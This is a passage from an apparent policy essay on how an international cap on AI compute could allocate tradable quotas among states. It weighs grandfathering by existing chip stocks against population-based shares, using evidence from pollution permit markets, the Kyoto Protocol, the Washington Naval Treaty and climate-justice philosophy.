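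If every permit costs the same amount to trade, the first allocation usually still doesn't affect who uses the compute. Suppose the fee is 10 per permit. Trade between A and B stops once the next unit is worth only 10 more in A than in B, which happens when A has 75 units. Under the existing-shares rule's 75/25 split, A starts with 75 and buys nothing. Under the population rule's 20/80 split, A buys 55 permits and also ends up with 75, but the traders pay 550 in fees.

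If the cost per permit rises with the size of the trade, the final allocation depends on the first one. For example, if the fee starts at zero and rises by 0.5 with each further permit, A ends up with 79 units under the 75/25 split but only 68 under the 20/80 split. With bulk discounts, larger trades cost less per permit, so moving the first allocation further from the efficient one can instead bring the final outcome closer to it.

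Stavins thinks the trading cost per permit is unlikely to rise with the size of a purchase, because traders can split a large purchase into small ones unless each carries a high fixed cost. Governments may be an exception. Few people would care if India sold 1,000 permits to an American company, but if it sold 5 million, legislators and intelligence agencies in both countries would want to examine the deal, even if it were split into small parcels. Stavins also warns that requiring traders to get approval in advance raises costs and discourages trade. Fowlie and Perloff, citing an earlier paper by Montero, add that uncertainty about approval can leave permits with their first holders even when the cost of trading each one is constant.

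The costs of trading have varied across pollution markets. Stavins reports that paperwork wiped out nearly all the gains from trading permits for discharges into the Fox River in Wisconsin. A market for lead in petrol worked well in the 1980s because it had few administrative requirements and the refineries were used to making deals with one another. In the Los Angeles market that Fowlie and Perloff studied, traders put brokers' fees at 1 to 3 percent of a trade's value. At that rate, an American permit bill of $170 billion a year would add $2 billion to $5 billion in fees, which is too little to justify choosing one allocation rule over the other. Political approval would probably be a larger obstacle to trading than fees.

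The first allocation can also change states' demand for compute by making some of them richer. The derivation above excludes this effect because a company that maximises profit has no reason to install more chips just because it received money, but a government or a household might. The $40 billion a year that India would earn at $5,000 a permit is roughly 1 percent of its GDP. If India's demand for compute rose in line with its income, it would use about 1 percent more, which would barely change the world total. In the poorest countries, the quota would be worth about $30 per person, a noticeable sum where annual output is a few hundred dollars per person. But those countries use so little AI compute that even doubling it would barely change the world's distribution.

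This could change if a lack of finance keeps a country from building data centres. Money from permits could then pay for them, and the country would use compute that it would otherwise have sold. The effect would also be much larger if permits were worth the trillions that Plan A's figures suggest.

### What the tests found

Baudry (2020) notes that researchers have found trading frictions throughout permit markets. In a 2011 paper, Robert Hahn and Stavins reviewed how permit programmes had performed and found support for the independence property in some but not all. A US federal appeals court was more doubtful in 2008, when it ruled against a large federal trading programme. It said the property would hold only if trading costs were small, "which is hardly likely".

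It is hard to test whether the first allocation of permits changes who uses them, because regulators tend to give more permits to companies that would pollute more anyway. A simple comparison then makes it look as if permits cause pollution. Grandfathered compute permits would create the same problem. The United States would have the most permits and the most chips, but this would not show that the permits had kept the chips there.

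Fowlie and Perloff found a way around this in RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxide permits that began in the Los Angeles area in 1994. Each facility's allocation fell once a year. To keep facilities from all trading at the last minute on the same date, the regulator randomly assigned each one to a cycle ending in December or June. Facilities in the June group kept their older, larger allocation for the first half of the year, so by chance they got about 13 percent more permits than otherwise similar facilities in the December group.

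Fowlie and Perloff's study covers 360 facilities from 1994 to 2003. In the simple comparison, facilities with 10 percent more permits emitted 4 to 5 percent more. When they used only the differences in permits that came from random assignment, 10 percent more permits lowered emissions by an estimated 0.8 percent in one version and 4.2 percent in the other, but neither estimate is statistically different from zero. The simple correlation also disappeared in 2001–2003, when the regulator cut every facility's allocation at the same rate.

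These results are not very precise. In the first version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 6 percent and includes the effect suggested by the simple comparison. The second version rules out a rise of more than about 1 percent. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the version published in 2013, gives slightly different numbers (376 firms and 15 percent more permits) and calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not proof of it.

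The more serious limitation for compute is that random assignment changed when facilities received their permits but not how many they received over the life of the programme. Fowlie and Perloff therefore can't say whether a permanently larger allocation would have led a company to make different long-term investments. Most facilities complied by adjusting fuel or production, whereas a compute quota would mainly affect decisions about building data centres. The study also can't show whether an unequal allocation helps large traders use their market power. Its main results leave out 27 electricity generators because they could influence prices, although including them made little difference.

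More recently, *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) studied the European carbon market, where a rule change took free permits away from power producers. It compared their emissions before and after the change with those of companies that the change did not affect in the same way. The independence property held for the sector as a whole and for large emitters, which bought more permits. Small emitters seemed to respond to their allocation, perhaps because of trading costs or habit, but they accounted for too little of the total to change the overall result.

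In *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) mostly confirmed the result for large emitters but mostly failed to reproduce the one for small emitters. When they changed the definition of which firms the reform had affected, most of the estimates switched sign. The finding for the sector is probably right, but it is less solid than the original paper suggests.

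Zaklan's result suggests that a company won't stop using compute just because it has to buy permits. According to a Berlin School of Economics summary of his study, politicians can use free permits as a bargaining tool without much distortion in comparable settings. A market in compute quotas among states would not be comparable, because the European producers and the Los Angeles facilities each traded under a single authority that enforced the rules for everyone, and no government was negotiating with a rival over the permits. The evidence that the first allocation doesn't change who uses the compute is therefore much stronger for trade among companies in one country than for trade between countries.

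### Selling compute instead of quota

A state with spare quota could also use it at home by hosting data centres and renting out the compute. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) models this kind of trade among 85 countries. He assumes no cap, so applying his results to quotas extends his model.

Lokshin calculates that hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost of compute. Since everyone buys chips at world prices, cheap electricity and a cool climate save little, and production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Hardware costs roughly $7,000 a year per H100-equivalent, so that difference is about $900 to $1,600 a year.

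Most of the gain from trading permits therefore has to come from differences in what companies can earn with a chip, rather than from moving chips to cheaper places. Those earnings depend on a company's models, engineers and customers. In the example, this is why A's first unit is worth twice as much as B's. But an American company can run its models and serve its customers from chips abroad. If it can do this almost as profitably in Kenya as in Virginia, it can make good use of Kenya's quota even if Kenya has no AI companies.

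If a treaty counted compute by location, B could keep all 80 of its permits, run 80 units at home and rent 60 of those units to companies from A. Those companies would use 80 units in total, the same as if they had bought the permits. The rent would have to cover the cost of the hardware, and B could add the value of the permits. This would not work under a treaty that counted compute by user, because A's companies would need A's permits wherever the chips were.

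Even without a cap, low costs rarely attract data centres. In Lokshin's model, Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any other country, but it has just 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. Lokshin attributes this to weak institutions, which make buyers worry about data protection, changing regulations and unenforced power contracts. When he adds an extra cost for political distrust between buyer and seller, several low-cost countries lose nearly all their potential exports to rich countries.

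Borrowing costs are another obstacle. According to Lokshin, if a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each chip costs about $0.29 more per hour. That is about $2,500 a year, more than the entire difference in production costs between countries.

The scarcity rent created by a cap would give companies a new reason to use data centres in countries with spare quota. If governments restricted permit sales and a permit cost $1,000 in the United States, an American company that rented from a local operator in one of those countries would save $1,000 on the permit but pay $2,500 more for finance. At a permit price of $10,000, renting would be well worth it even if distrust added a sizeable extra cost. If companies could trade permits freely across borders, the price would be the same everywhere and renting would lose this advantage. Renting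 compute is therefore a fallback for when permit trade is restricted, and it works best when the cap is tight.

Moving compute abroad is also slower than buying permits, which lets an American company leave its existing chips where they are. Under a population rule, other countries would need room for about 34 million H100-equivalents to host all the compute for which the United States lacked quota. At $35,000 each, these would cost about $1.2 trillion, nearly four times the $310 billion that Lokshin gives for all foreign investment in data centres in 2025. If the cap grew quickly, companies could put new chips abroad instead of moving old ones, so the problem would shrink after a few years.

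A small country such as Kyrgyzstan could sell permits more easily than it could use them. With about 7 million people, it would receive roughly 44,000 permits under a population rule, worth about $220 million a year at $5,000 each. It could sell them in the first week. Hosting the same amount of compute would require about twelve times its present data-centre capacity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100 with cooling. It would also need foreign customers who trusted it with their data.

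## Why allocate by existing shares, and why not?

If permits trade freely, the allocation rule mainly decides who pays whom. Anyone defending grandfathering, which allocates permits by existing shares, therefore has to explain why the United States should receive about 72 percent of them when it has 4 percent of the world's people. Philosophers have debated a similar question about greenhouse gas emissions, and most of them reject grandfathering, although governments use it. The arguments below extend their work from emissions to compute.

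Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. Strong grandfathering counts only past use. Moderate grandfathering treats past use as a reason for a larger share that other reasons can outweigh. Weak grandfathering uses it only to break ties. In the formula behind the allocation table, the strong version sets the weight *w* on existing shares to 1, and the moderate version sets it between 0 and 1. Nearly all philosophers who defend grandfathering defend the moderate version.

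### Getting the big holders to sign

The practical argument for allocation by existing shares is that a cap achieves little unless the states with most of the chips join it, and those states will refuse quotas far below what they already use. A cap that favours them is still better than no cap, so the other states should accept it.

This may be a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make the deal fair. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) compares such concessions to negotiating with the Mafia to avoid a bloodbath. Knight compares them to protection money, which it can be sensible to pay even though extortion is wrong.

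The premise that the big holders would refuse is also less certain than it looks. A government should compare a deal with what would happen without one. If Washington believed that an uncapped race could end in catastrophe, it might accept a small quota and buy the rest of the permits it needed. At $5,000 a permit, the bill under population-based shares would be about half a percent of US GDP. Congress might still refuse, but more because of how the payment looked to voters than because the country couldn't afford it.

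The argument that states should get concessions because they could refuse to join also applies to states with little compute. India has only about 2 percent of the world's compute, but it could damage the scheme by staying out and hosting data centres for companies that wanted to escape the cap. By that reasoning India should get a concession too, and a quota based on its existing share wouldn't be one.

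### Investments made under the old rules

Companies bought their chips lawfully and expected to run them. Many people think a government that changes the rules should protect those who relied on the old ones, at least for a while. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, extends this argument to countries. Suppose two equally rich countries emit 10 tonnes and 5 tonnes, and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would make the first country cut 5 tonnes and the second nothing. Shares of 6 and 4 would make them cut 4 tonnes and 1 tonne, which would probably do less harm overall, because people in the first country have built their lives around high emissions.

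Knight's real-world example is Australia and Germany, which are about equally well off, although Australians emit twice as much per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would mean a 67 percent cut in Australia and a 33 percent cut in Germany. With limits of 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, the cuts would be 56 and 44 percent. Knight adds that permit trading doesn't remove the problem, because the high emitter would be poorer after buying the permits it needed. He puts the needs of poor countries first, so his argument matters mainly for dividing what is left among rich ones.

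For compute, a comparable pair might be the United States and the European Union. By the allocation table's figures, the United States has about 18 times as much compute per inhabitant. Knight's argument would give Americans more than Europeans, but not 18 times as much, since he denies that entitlements should rise in proportion to past use. It is also harder to decide whose losses count for compute, because Australians themselves drive the cars and heat the houses that produce their emissions, whereas American data centres serve customers around the world. If some of those data centres shut down, much of the harm would fall on people outside the United States.

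A growing cap weakens the argument further, because it might not require any state to cut anything. The table below shows the weight a mixed rule would have to put on existing shares for the American quota to cover all the chips now in the United States.

| Size of the cap | Smallest weight on existing shares |
|---|---|
| Equal to present compute | 100% |
| Twice present compute | 47% |
| Four times present compute | 20% |
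| Eight times present compute | 7% |
| About 17 times present compute | 0% |

At Plan A's fourfold annual growth, the cap would reach 17 times present compute in a little over two years. From then on, even a quota based purely on population would cover every chip the United States had at the start. Avoiding disruption therefore justifies strong grandfathering only if the cap freezes compute at its present level. American companies would still lose some planned growth, but they wouldn't yet have bought the chips for it.

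Philosophers disagree about whether people who should have expected a change deserve protection from it. Axel Gosseries, whose view Knight discusses, would deny compensation to those who should have recognised that the old arrangement was obviously illegitimate. For emissions, he thinks people should have recognised this by 1995. Knight replies that most individuals did not choose their country's energy system and had no clear evidence that their own actions were wrong.

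The same disagreement would arise over compute. AI 2040's *Plan A* gives as its best guess that the heads of four leading AI companies understand the danger of racing to superintelligence and are going ahead anyway. If that is right, those companies can hardly claim that a cap took them by surprise, although someone whose pension fund owns shares in them has a better claim.

Even a good claim of this kind is temporary. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) describes Rudolf Schuessler's proposal to treat grandfathering as a temporary buffer against bad luck. Rich countries learned about global warming only after their economies had come to depend on fossil fuels, so Schuessler would give them time to adapt. Adapting power stations and cities could take decades. AI chips may last about five years, so a buffer for their owners could end after about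 five years.

### Does building the capacity create a right to it?

A permanent quota needs a stronger argument, and Bovens takes one from John Locke's theory of property. Suppose people may fence and farm parts of an unused commons as long as they leave enough equally good land for others and take no more than they can use. When further fencing would start to harm others, the community closes the commons and existing farmers keep their land. Some people then have large farms and others have none, even though everyone followed the rules. Bovens argues that industrial countries similarly acquired a claim to use the atmosphere, and that negotiators should give some weight to investments made before emissions became harmful.

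Part of Bovens's argument suits compute well. A country's emissions harm third parties, such as the people of Tuvalu, but don't directly prevent other countries from emitting. The right to emit becomes scarce only because we want to prevent that harm. Bovens compares this to a district with plenty of farmland, where more farms would spoil the countryside for people from a nearby city. He thinks that if the authorities banned new farms, they would leave the old ones alone. Similarly, American data centres don't stop India from building its own, and a cap would limit both countries to protect everyone from what more AI might do.

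The condition about leaving enough for others is harder to meet. The United States has used export controls to keep the best chips from China, so China's share is low partly because of American policy. The United States may have had good security reasons, but it can't also claim that it left as much for China as it took for itself.

The argument also doesn't cover what people acquired after the harm began. Nobody knows when compute will begin to cause harm, or whether it already has. If the harm began a year before the baseline date, and the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold in that year, about 70 percent of the chips were acquired too late to support a claim.

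Bovens would start from existing use, weigh it against poverty, equality and responsibility for past harm, and let the shares converge rather than freeze them. He says it would be "bordering on moral madness" to fix American and Indian emission rights per person at a hypothetical 100 to 1 because that was once the ratio. By the allocation table's figures, the ratio for compute is about 150 to 1.

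Knight objects even to that starting point, because people born later never had a chance to claim anything. Schuessler, as Kamminga reports, compares the atmosphere to a cake and argues that eating the first slices quickly doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share of the rest. This objection works less well for compute, because running a data centre this year doesn't use up any of next year's cap.

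Kamminga thinks both sides wrongly treat natural resources as a gift of nature to humanity. Oil was of little use until people invented drilling and engines, and uranium was just rock until people learned to extract and use it. He argues that the societies that turned such materials into resources therefore have a special claim to use them. His argument fits chips better than oil, since chips don't exist until people make them.

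The argument that creating a resource earns a state a larger quota doesn't support giving quotas to whoever has the chips now. US companies design most of these chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines. If the argument is right, Taiwan and the Netherlands should get larger quotas even if they run few data centres. The buyers have paid the makers for the chips, but that payment didn't buy the makers' claim to a larger quota.

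The political philosopher Simon Caney objected in 2009 that grandfathering ignores need, so it could lock poor countries into poverty, and that it rewards the countries that caused the problem (quoted in Kamminga). For compute, the first objection depends on whether a country needs a quota in order to develop. A hospital in India can use a model that runs in Virginia, though it may have to pay more for it under a cap. The second depends on whether the companies that built the most compute have put others at risk. Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012) also rejects equal emission rights per person, so his case against grandfathering isn't a case for dividing quotas by population.

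### Who should get the scarcity rent?

Even if a company has a good claim to its chips, it doesn't follow that it should get the scarcity rent. In the earlier example of a $1,000 permit, the cap raises a chip's yearly revenue from $2,000 to $3,000. An owner that has to buy the permit still keeps $2,000, while one that gets it for free keeps $3,000, which includes $1,000 it could not have expected when it bought the chip.

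If the cap forces a company to switch off chips it has already bought, the company could reasonably ask to be compensated for the loss. For example, a company that paid $35,000 for a chip and planned to use it for five years would lose about $21,000 if it had to stop after two. But that would justify one fixed payment, whereas a grandfathered quota grows when governments raise the cap.

A Lockean might reply that owners often profit when something they own becomes scarce. Bovens discusses an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in a desert dries up except one. Nozick suggests that the owner may charge a high price if the well survived because of good management, but not if it survived by luck. A compute cap fits neither case, because governments create the scarcity on purpose, and the states that would profit from it help write the treaty.

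Still, people accept allocation by existing use in less important cases. Bovens imagines a crowded lake where the authorities license the existing boats and let owners sell their licences. He sees little wrong with this, because people without a licence can find another lake or another hobby. Countries that can't industrialise have no such alternative, and he thinks their claims should override those of existing users. Compute today probably falls somewhere between the two cases. In Plan A's world of the 2030s, where AI and robots do most of the work, it would be much closer to industry.

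In Europe's carbon market, the rent from free permits went to the power companies that received them. Knight notes that EU governments had to give businesses at least 95 percent of the permits free in 2005–2007 and at least 90 percent in 2008–2012. Power companies raised their prices anyway, because every permit they used was one they could have sold. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the permits' value. In 2008 Point Carbon, a market research company, forecast for the environmental group WWF that power companies in five countries would earn windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion by 2012. Permit prices then fell below the range Point Carbon had assumed, so the actual profits were probably smaller. From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits.

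AI companies would have the same reason to charge customers for permits they received for free. At $5,000 each, Washington's permits would be worth $180 billion a year. If Washington gave them away, a few large companies would get most of that value. An auction would send the money to the US Treasury instead.

Neither method would help customers abroad. If a fifth of US compute served foreign customers, and companies passed on the full permit price, they would pay the United States about $36 billion a year in scarcity rent. Grandfathering would therefore still move money between countries, through the price of AI services rather than payments for permits.

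### Building before the baseline date

If governments expect the treaty to reward existing chips, they have a reason to buy more before anyone counts them. Let *C* be the world's stock at the baseline date, *c* the part that one state holds and *K* the cap. The state's quota is *Kc/C*. One more chip raises the state's holdings, but it also raises the world total, so the gain is

extra permits per chip = K(1 − s)/C

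where *s* is the state's share of the stock.

If the cap is four times the existing stock, one more chip brings 3.4 permits to a state with 15 percent of the world's compute and 1.0 to a state with 75 percent. The larger state gains less because each chip it buys raises the world total, which reduces the permits it receives for the many chips it already has. Using the shares in the allocation table, China would gain 3.6 permits for each additional chip and the United States 1.1.

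Since the cap is fixed, any permits the buyer gains come from other states. The United States would lose about 2.9 permits for each extra Chinese chip, while China would lose only 0.4 for each extra American chip. But the United States can afford to buy many more chips, so China would still have reason to worry.

The incentive could be large. At $5,000 a permit, 3.6 permits are worth $18,000 a year, so a $35,000 chip would pay for itself in about two years even if it were never used. If every state expanded in proportion, the shares would stay the same, but a treaty meant to slow AI would have caused a rush to buy chips. Locke's rule against taking more than one can use would exclude those idle chips, but inspectors would have trouble proving why a government had bought them.

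The result also depends on negotiators setting the cap as a fixed number. If they instead set it at four times whatever exists on the day, each additional chip would give its owner four permits, regardless of the owner's share, and raise the cap. A mixed rule with half its weight on existing shares would halve the incentive to add chips.

The obvious remedy is to set the baseline at a date before anyone expected the rule, which works well when stocks change slowly. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, however, a baseline one year back counts only about 30 percent of the present stock, and one two years back counts 9 percent. Most of the chips whose owners would complain about disruption would then earn no quota. An early date would also affect the main parties differently. The American share was a little over 60 percent at the end of 2024, so the United States would give up about a tenth of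 the cap in exchange for stopping a rush.

Basing quotas on a past date creates another problem, because governments would have to agree on old records. Grandfathering gives states a reason to declare hidden chips, since each one increases their quota. This could matter a lot for China, because smuggled chips may have added about 4 percentage points to its share. But the United States is unlikely to want to award permits for chips that reached China in breach of American law. States might also declare chips that didn't exist, and inspectors visiting a data centre now can't see what it held two years ago.

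Governments could avoid relying on old data by updating the baseline each year, but that would bring the incentive back. It would also make trading permits riskier. Suppose next year's quotas follow this year's use and the cap grows fourfold. A state that sells one permit this year uses one unit less, so it gets four fewer permits next year and the buyer gets four more. The one-year sale has permanently transferred part of the seller's quota. The price might rise to reflect this, but many governments would probably refuse to sell.

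### Kyoto's baseline year

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for rich and former communist countries as percentages of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Knight notes that most had to cut to 92 percent of the 1990 level, while Australia was allowed 108 percent and Iceland 110. He counts this as moderate grandfathering, because the targets started from past emissions but were adjusted for other considerations.

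Russia and Ukraine got permits for 100 percent of their 1990 emissions, although their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union and their emissions were already far below that level. Critics called the permits for pollution that no longer existed "hot air". Point Carbon estimated in 2012 that all countries together had about 13 billion tonnes of surplus permits from the first period, equal to about two years of American emissions. Russia held nearly 6 billion tonnes of the surplus and Ukraine about 2.6 billion. Much of it went unsold because many governments were unwilling to buy permits that represented no effort to cut pollution.

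The surplus also illustrates the argument from consent. Kyoto could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 ratified it. After the United States withdrew, the others couldn't reach that number without Russia, so it helped that Russia had something to gain. Russia ratified in 2004, though it also wanted European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

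A compute treaty could produce a surplus in the same way. If it counted chips by location, Malaysia would get a quota of about 2.35 units for the compute that Chinese companies rent in Johor. If those companies left after the baseline date, Malaysia could sell the permits at $5,000 each for nearly $6 billion a year, even though it received them only because the companies were renting there on that date.

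Any single base date gives weight to accidents. Knight's example is a cold country that has an unusually warm winter in the base year, emits little and then gets too few permits for normal winters. For compute, the accident could be a delayed shipment or a temporary export ban. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some former communist countries could choose other base years, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. Averaging compute over three years would reduce the effect of a late delivery, but compute is growing so fast that the average would mostly reflect the final year, when states had the most reason to build.

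### The Washington Naval Treaty

Arms control is a closer precedent in one respect, because the parties were rivals who feared each other. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the main naval powers to stop building battleships and base their future fleets on existing strength. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 ships totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

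Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one, but its naval experts wanted 70. They argued that a fleet needed a large advantage to cross the Pacific and win, so 70 percent would be enough for defence and 60 would not. They also disputed the American count of existing strength, which gave partial credit for unfinished ships. By their own method, Japan already had about 70 percent. Japan eventually accepted 60 percent along with a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60, as their leader, Herbert Yardley, revealed in *The American Black Chamber* (1931).

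The parties even disagreed about whether the battleship *Mutsu* counted as an existing ship. The Americans listed it as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it. Japan said it was complete, and many Japanese people, including schoolchildren, had given money to build it. In the end Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, while the Americans finished two more battleships and the British built two new ones.

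Compute negotiators would face this dispute on a much larger scale. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, companies will add 2.3 times their current stock over the next year. Whether to count chips on order, or a data centre building that has no servers yet, could matter more than how to count the chips already running.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, and the navies competed in cruisers instead. A compute quota that left out consumer chips would similarly encourage states to compete in those chips. The treaty also had no market in tonnage, so we can learn little from it about trading permits.

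Japan's objection grew, and by 1934 it wanted the same limit as the United States and Britain. That December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. The ratio had lasted nearly fifteen years, in an industry where a battleship took several years to build. A state that accepted a small compute quota because it had few chips in the baseline year could have a very different AI industry within two or three years, and would probably ask for a new ratio much sooner than Japan did.

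## Why allocate by population, and why not?

Population-based shares let any government that signs tell its citizens that each of them counts for as much as an American. This avoids one version of the complaint that made Japan leave the naval treaty, which was that it would have a permanently smaller right than its rivals. The rule's defenders developed it for greenhouse gases, arguing that nobody owns the atmosphere. Because every AI chip has an owner, the argument needs a different starting point to work for compute.

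### The original argument

The best-known early argument for allocating by population came from India. The World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, had ranked India as the world's fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) objected to the institute's method. Nature absorbed about 17.5 billion of the 31.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people produced each year, and the institute had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, in effect grandfathering it. The United States got credit for 2.5 billion tonnes and India, with 3.4 times as many people, for 0.6 billion. Dividing the 17.5 billion tonnes by population would have given the United States about 0.8 billion and India about 2.8 billion.

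Agarwal and Narain wanted every country to receive tradable quotas in proportion to its population, adding up to what nature could absorb. Countries could sell what they didn't need at a fixed price, and those that emitted more than their own and their purchased quotas would pay a higher fine into a global climate fund. With permits at $15 a tonne and fines at $25, India would have received $8.3 billion a year. The United States would have paid $6.3 billion for permits and $38.3 billion in fines. (The booklet prints the permit price per thousand tonnes, but its totals only fit a price per tonne.)

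In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer asked why anyone should have a greater claim to the atmosphere than anyone else, and his first answer was that there is no reason. He also liked equal shares because they are simple enough for governments to agree on. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute in London had already set out a timetable for equal shares, called Contraction and Convergence, in which global emissions shrink and national shares move from existing levels to equality per person by an agreed date. Global Chance, a French energy association, adds the practical advantage that poor countries could buy clean technology with the money from their quotas instead of waiting for aid that rich countries had promised.

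All these versions rely on the premises that, first, nobody starts out with a title to the resource because nobody made it and, second, people have equal claims to whatever nobody made. The first premise is open to dispute even for carbon. Megan Blomfield pointed out in *Global Common Resources and the Just Distribution of Emission Shares* (2013) that forests and soils absorb some of the carbon, and they lie inside countries that claim to own them. Agarwal and Narain had partly conceded this when they wrote that, ideally, each country would first count its own forests and soils, and the world would share only the oceans and the lower atmosphere.

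### Owning a chip and owning a permit

The first premise is false for chips, because companies design, make and pay for them. It would be odd to conclude from human equality that everyone owns an equal part of Microsoft's data centres.

But the negotiators would be dividing permission to run chips, and a company can own a chip without owning that permission. Similarly, buying a car in New York didn't give a driver a licence to run it as a taxi. The city limited the number of taxis, which made each licence worth more than a million dollars at the peak in 2014.

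Someone could defend the original argument by suggesting that the world can absorb only so much AI before inspectors and safety researchers fall behind, and that nobody made this limit. Unlike the ocean's uptake of carbon, though, the limit depends on human work. Better inspection would raise it, and the countries with the best AI researchers might claim credit for that. For anyone who thinks that no amount of frontier training is safe, Agarwal and Narain's reasoning could also support a quota of zero for every country. They gave no country any share of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, because nature had no means of absorbing them.

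### Does the rent belong to everyone who signs?

A better replacement for the first premise starts from the scarcity rent, which exists only because governments agree to a cap. The rent therefore seems to belong to all the parties to the agreement, but that doesn't settle how to divide it among them.

The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, can produce shares that are far from proportional to population. It gives each member the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose the United States, China and Malaysia could create $90 billion of rent by agreeing on a cap. If the cap works whenever the United States and China both join, they get $45 billion each and Malaysia gets nothing. If Malaysia could ruin the cap by hosting everyone's data centres, all three are necessary and each gets $30 billion, which is about 39 times as much per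 person in Malaysia as in China.

To get those, we also have to assume that governments sign on behalf of their people and that people count equally. Many would accept this, but then the rule rests on the equality of persons, not on the origin of the rent. The argument also reaches fewer people than the original did. Everyone has a claim to the atmosphere, including people whose governments refuse to join the treaty, but a rent that belongs to the treaty's parties would leave those people out.

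Another argument is for returning the rent to the people who pay it. A cap raises the price of AI services, so much of the rent comes from customers. If governments refunded it in proportion to each country's number of users, India would get about 10 percent, based on its share of ChatGPT's users. That is far more than under grandfathering but far less than under a population rule.

### Payment for bearing the risk

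The other replacement is based on the danger AI poses. AI 2040 repeats its authors' earlier prediction that a race to superintelligence would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A data centre in Texas that made either outcome more likely would also endanger people in Bangladesh, without anyone having asked them. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue applies three everyday principles of fairness to environmental damage. One is that those who have gained by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry a larger burden afterwards. If this principle is extended to AI, companies should pay for the right to impose the risk, and the people who bear it should each receive a share of the money.

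Extinction would kill everyone, so equal shares fit this argument well. They fit less well with harms that may be spread unevenly. Job losses might fall hardest on countries that rely on call centres and programming for income, and cyberattacks on those that have put most of their services online. The permit price would not depend on the risk either. A chip used to answer customers' questions would need the same permit as one used to train a dangerous model, unless regulators charged more for risky uses.

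The payment's small size is a bigger problem. With a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents and a permit price of $5,000, the total rent is $250 billion a year, or about $30 for each person in the world. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at about $13 million, equivalent to $13 for removing a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, $30 covers a risk of about two in a million a year. Someone who thought the capped system still carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody each year would want $13,000 a year. If the risk were that high, the sensible response would be to lower the cap, whoever received the money. Many people also reject this way of pricing lives, partly because it gives lower values in poor countries.

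The risk argument is therefore strongest for modest risks that remain after governments have made the cap strict enough. It is also an argument for paying people, and has little bearing on who should run the chips.

### Population and need

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American law professors, criticised equal shares in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009). They thought population was a crude measure of need if the aim is to help the poor. Under compute quotas allocated by population, for example, a rich country that had been slow to build data centres could sell most of its quota. At $5,000 a permit, it could earn nearly $30 a year per inhabitant, about as much per person as Ethiopia would.

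Still, existing shares are a worse guide to need than population. Differences in use also correct some of population's error, because richer countries tend to run more chips and so have fewer permits left to sell. In the allocation table, India would earn about $27 per inhabitant and China, which is much richer, about $12. Negotiators could adjust the quotas for income, but they would have to agree on a measure of need, and the rule would lose the simplicity that Singer valued.

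Posner and Sunstein's objection works against defending equal shares as aid, but not against the view that the rent already belongs to everybody. Under that view, need doesn't settle who gets the rent, just as a rich person is still entitled to an inheritance even if a poorer cousin needs it more.

Caney's deeper objection is that equal shares isolate one good from everything else that matters to people. He argues that justice concerns what people have overall, so someone with poor health care and little income might be due more than an equal share of emission permits. An equal share of today's compute is roughly 0.006 of an H100-equivalent per person, but a Kenyan needs a diagnosis or a job and has no special need for that compute.

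Tradability seems to help here, because nobody has to use the permits they receive. Caney himself separates the fair distribution of permits from the distribution of emissions, and supports trading. But if permits are equivalent to money, it is harder to explain why they should go equally to everyone instead of to the poorest.

McLaughlin, in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, defends equal shares against this kind of criticism, partly by arguing that they can reflect historical responsibility for climate change, since a country that has taken more than its fair share of the atmosphere's capacity owes something to the others. This argument applies poorly to compute, because last year's data centres didn't use up any of next year's cap.

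A more practical and perhaps better reply is that negotiators who create a scarcity rent have to give it to somebody, and they can't wait until they have settled every other question of global justice. If they don't decide who gets it, most of the money will probably stay with the companies that already have the chips. On this view, Caney's point is a reason to compare the population rule with other uses of the rent, such as a fund for the poorest countries, but it doesn't support grandfathering.

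### Paying governments regardless of conduct

The quotas would go to governments, and some of those governments steal. Posner and Sunstein also raised this problem. North Korea has about 26 million people, so at $5,000 a permit it could earn nearly $800 million a year just for signing the agreement and not building data centres it could hardly afford. An aid agency can stop paying a government that spends the money on weapons, but a country that owns its quota can keep selling it no matter how it spends the proceeds.

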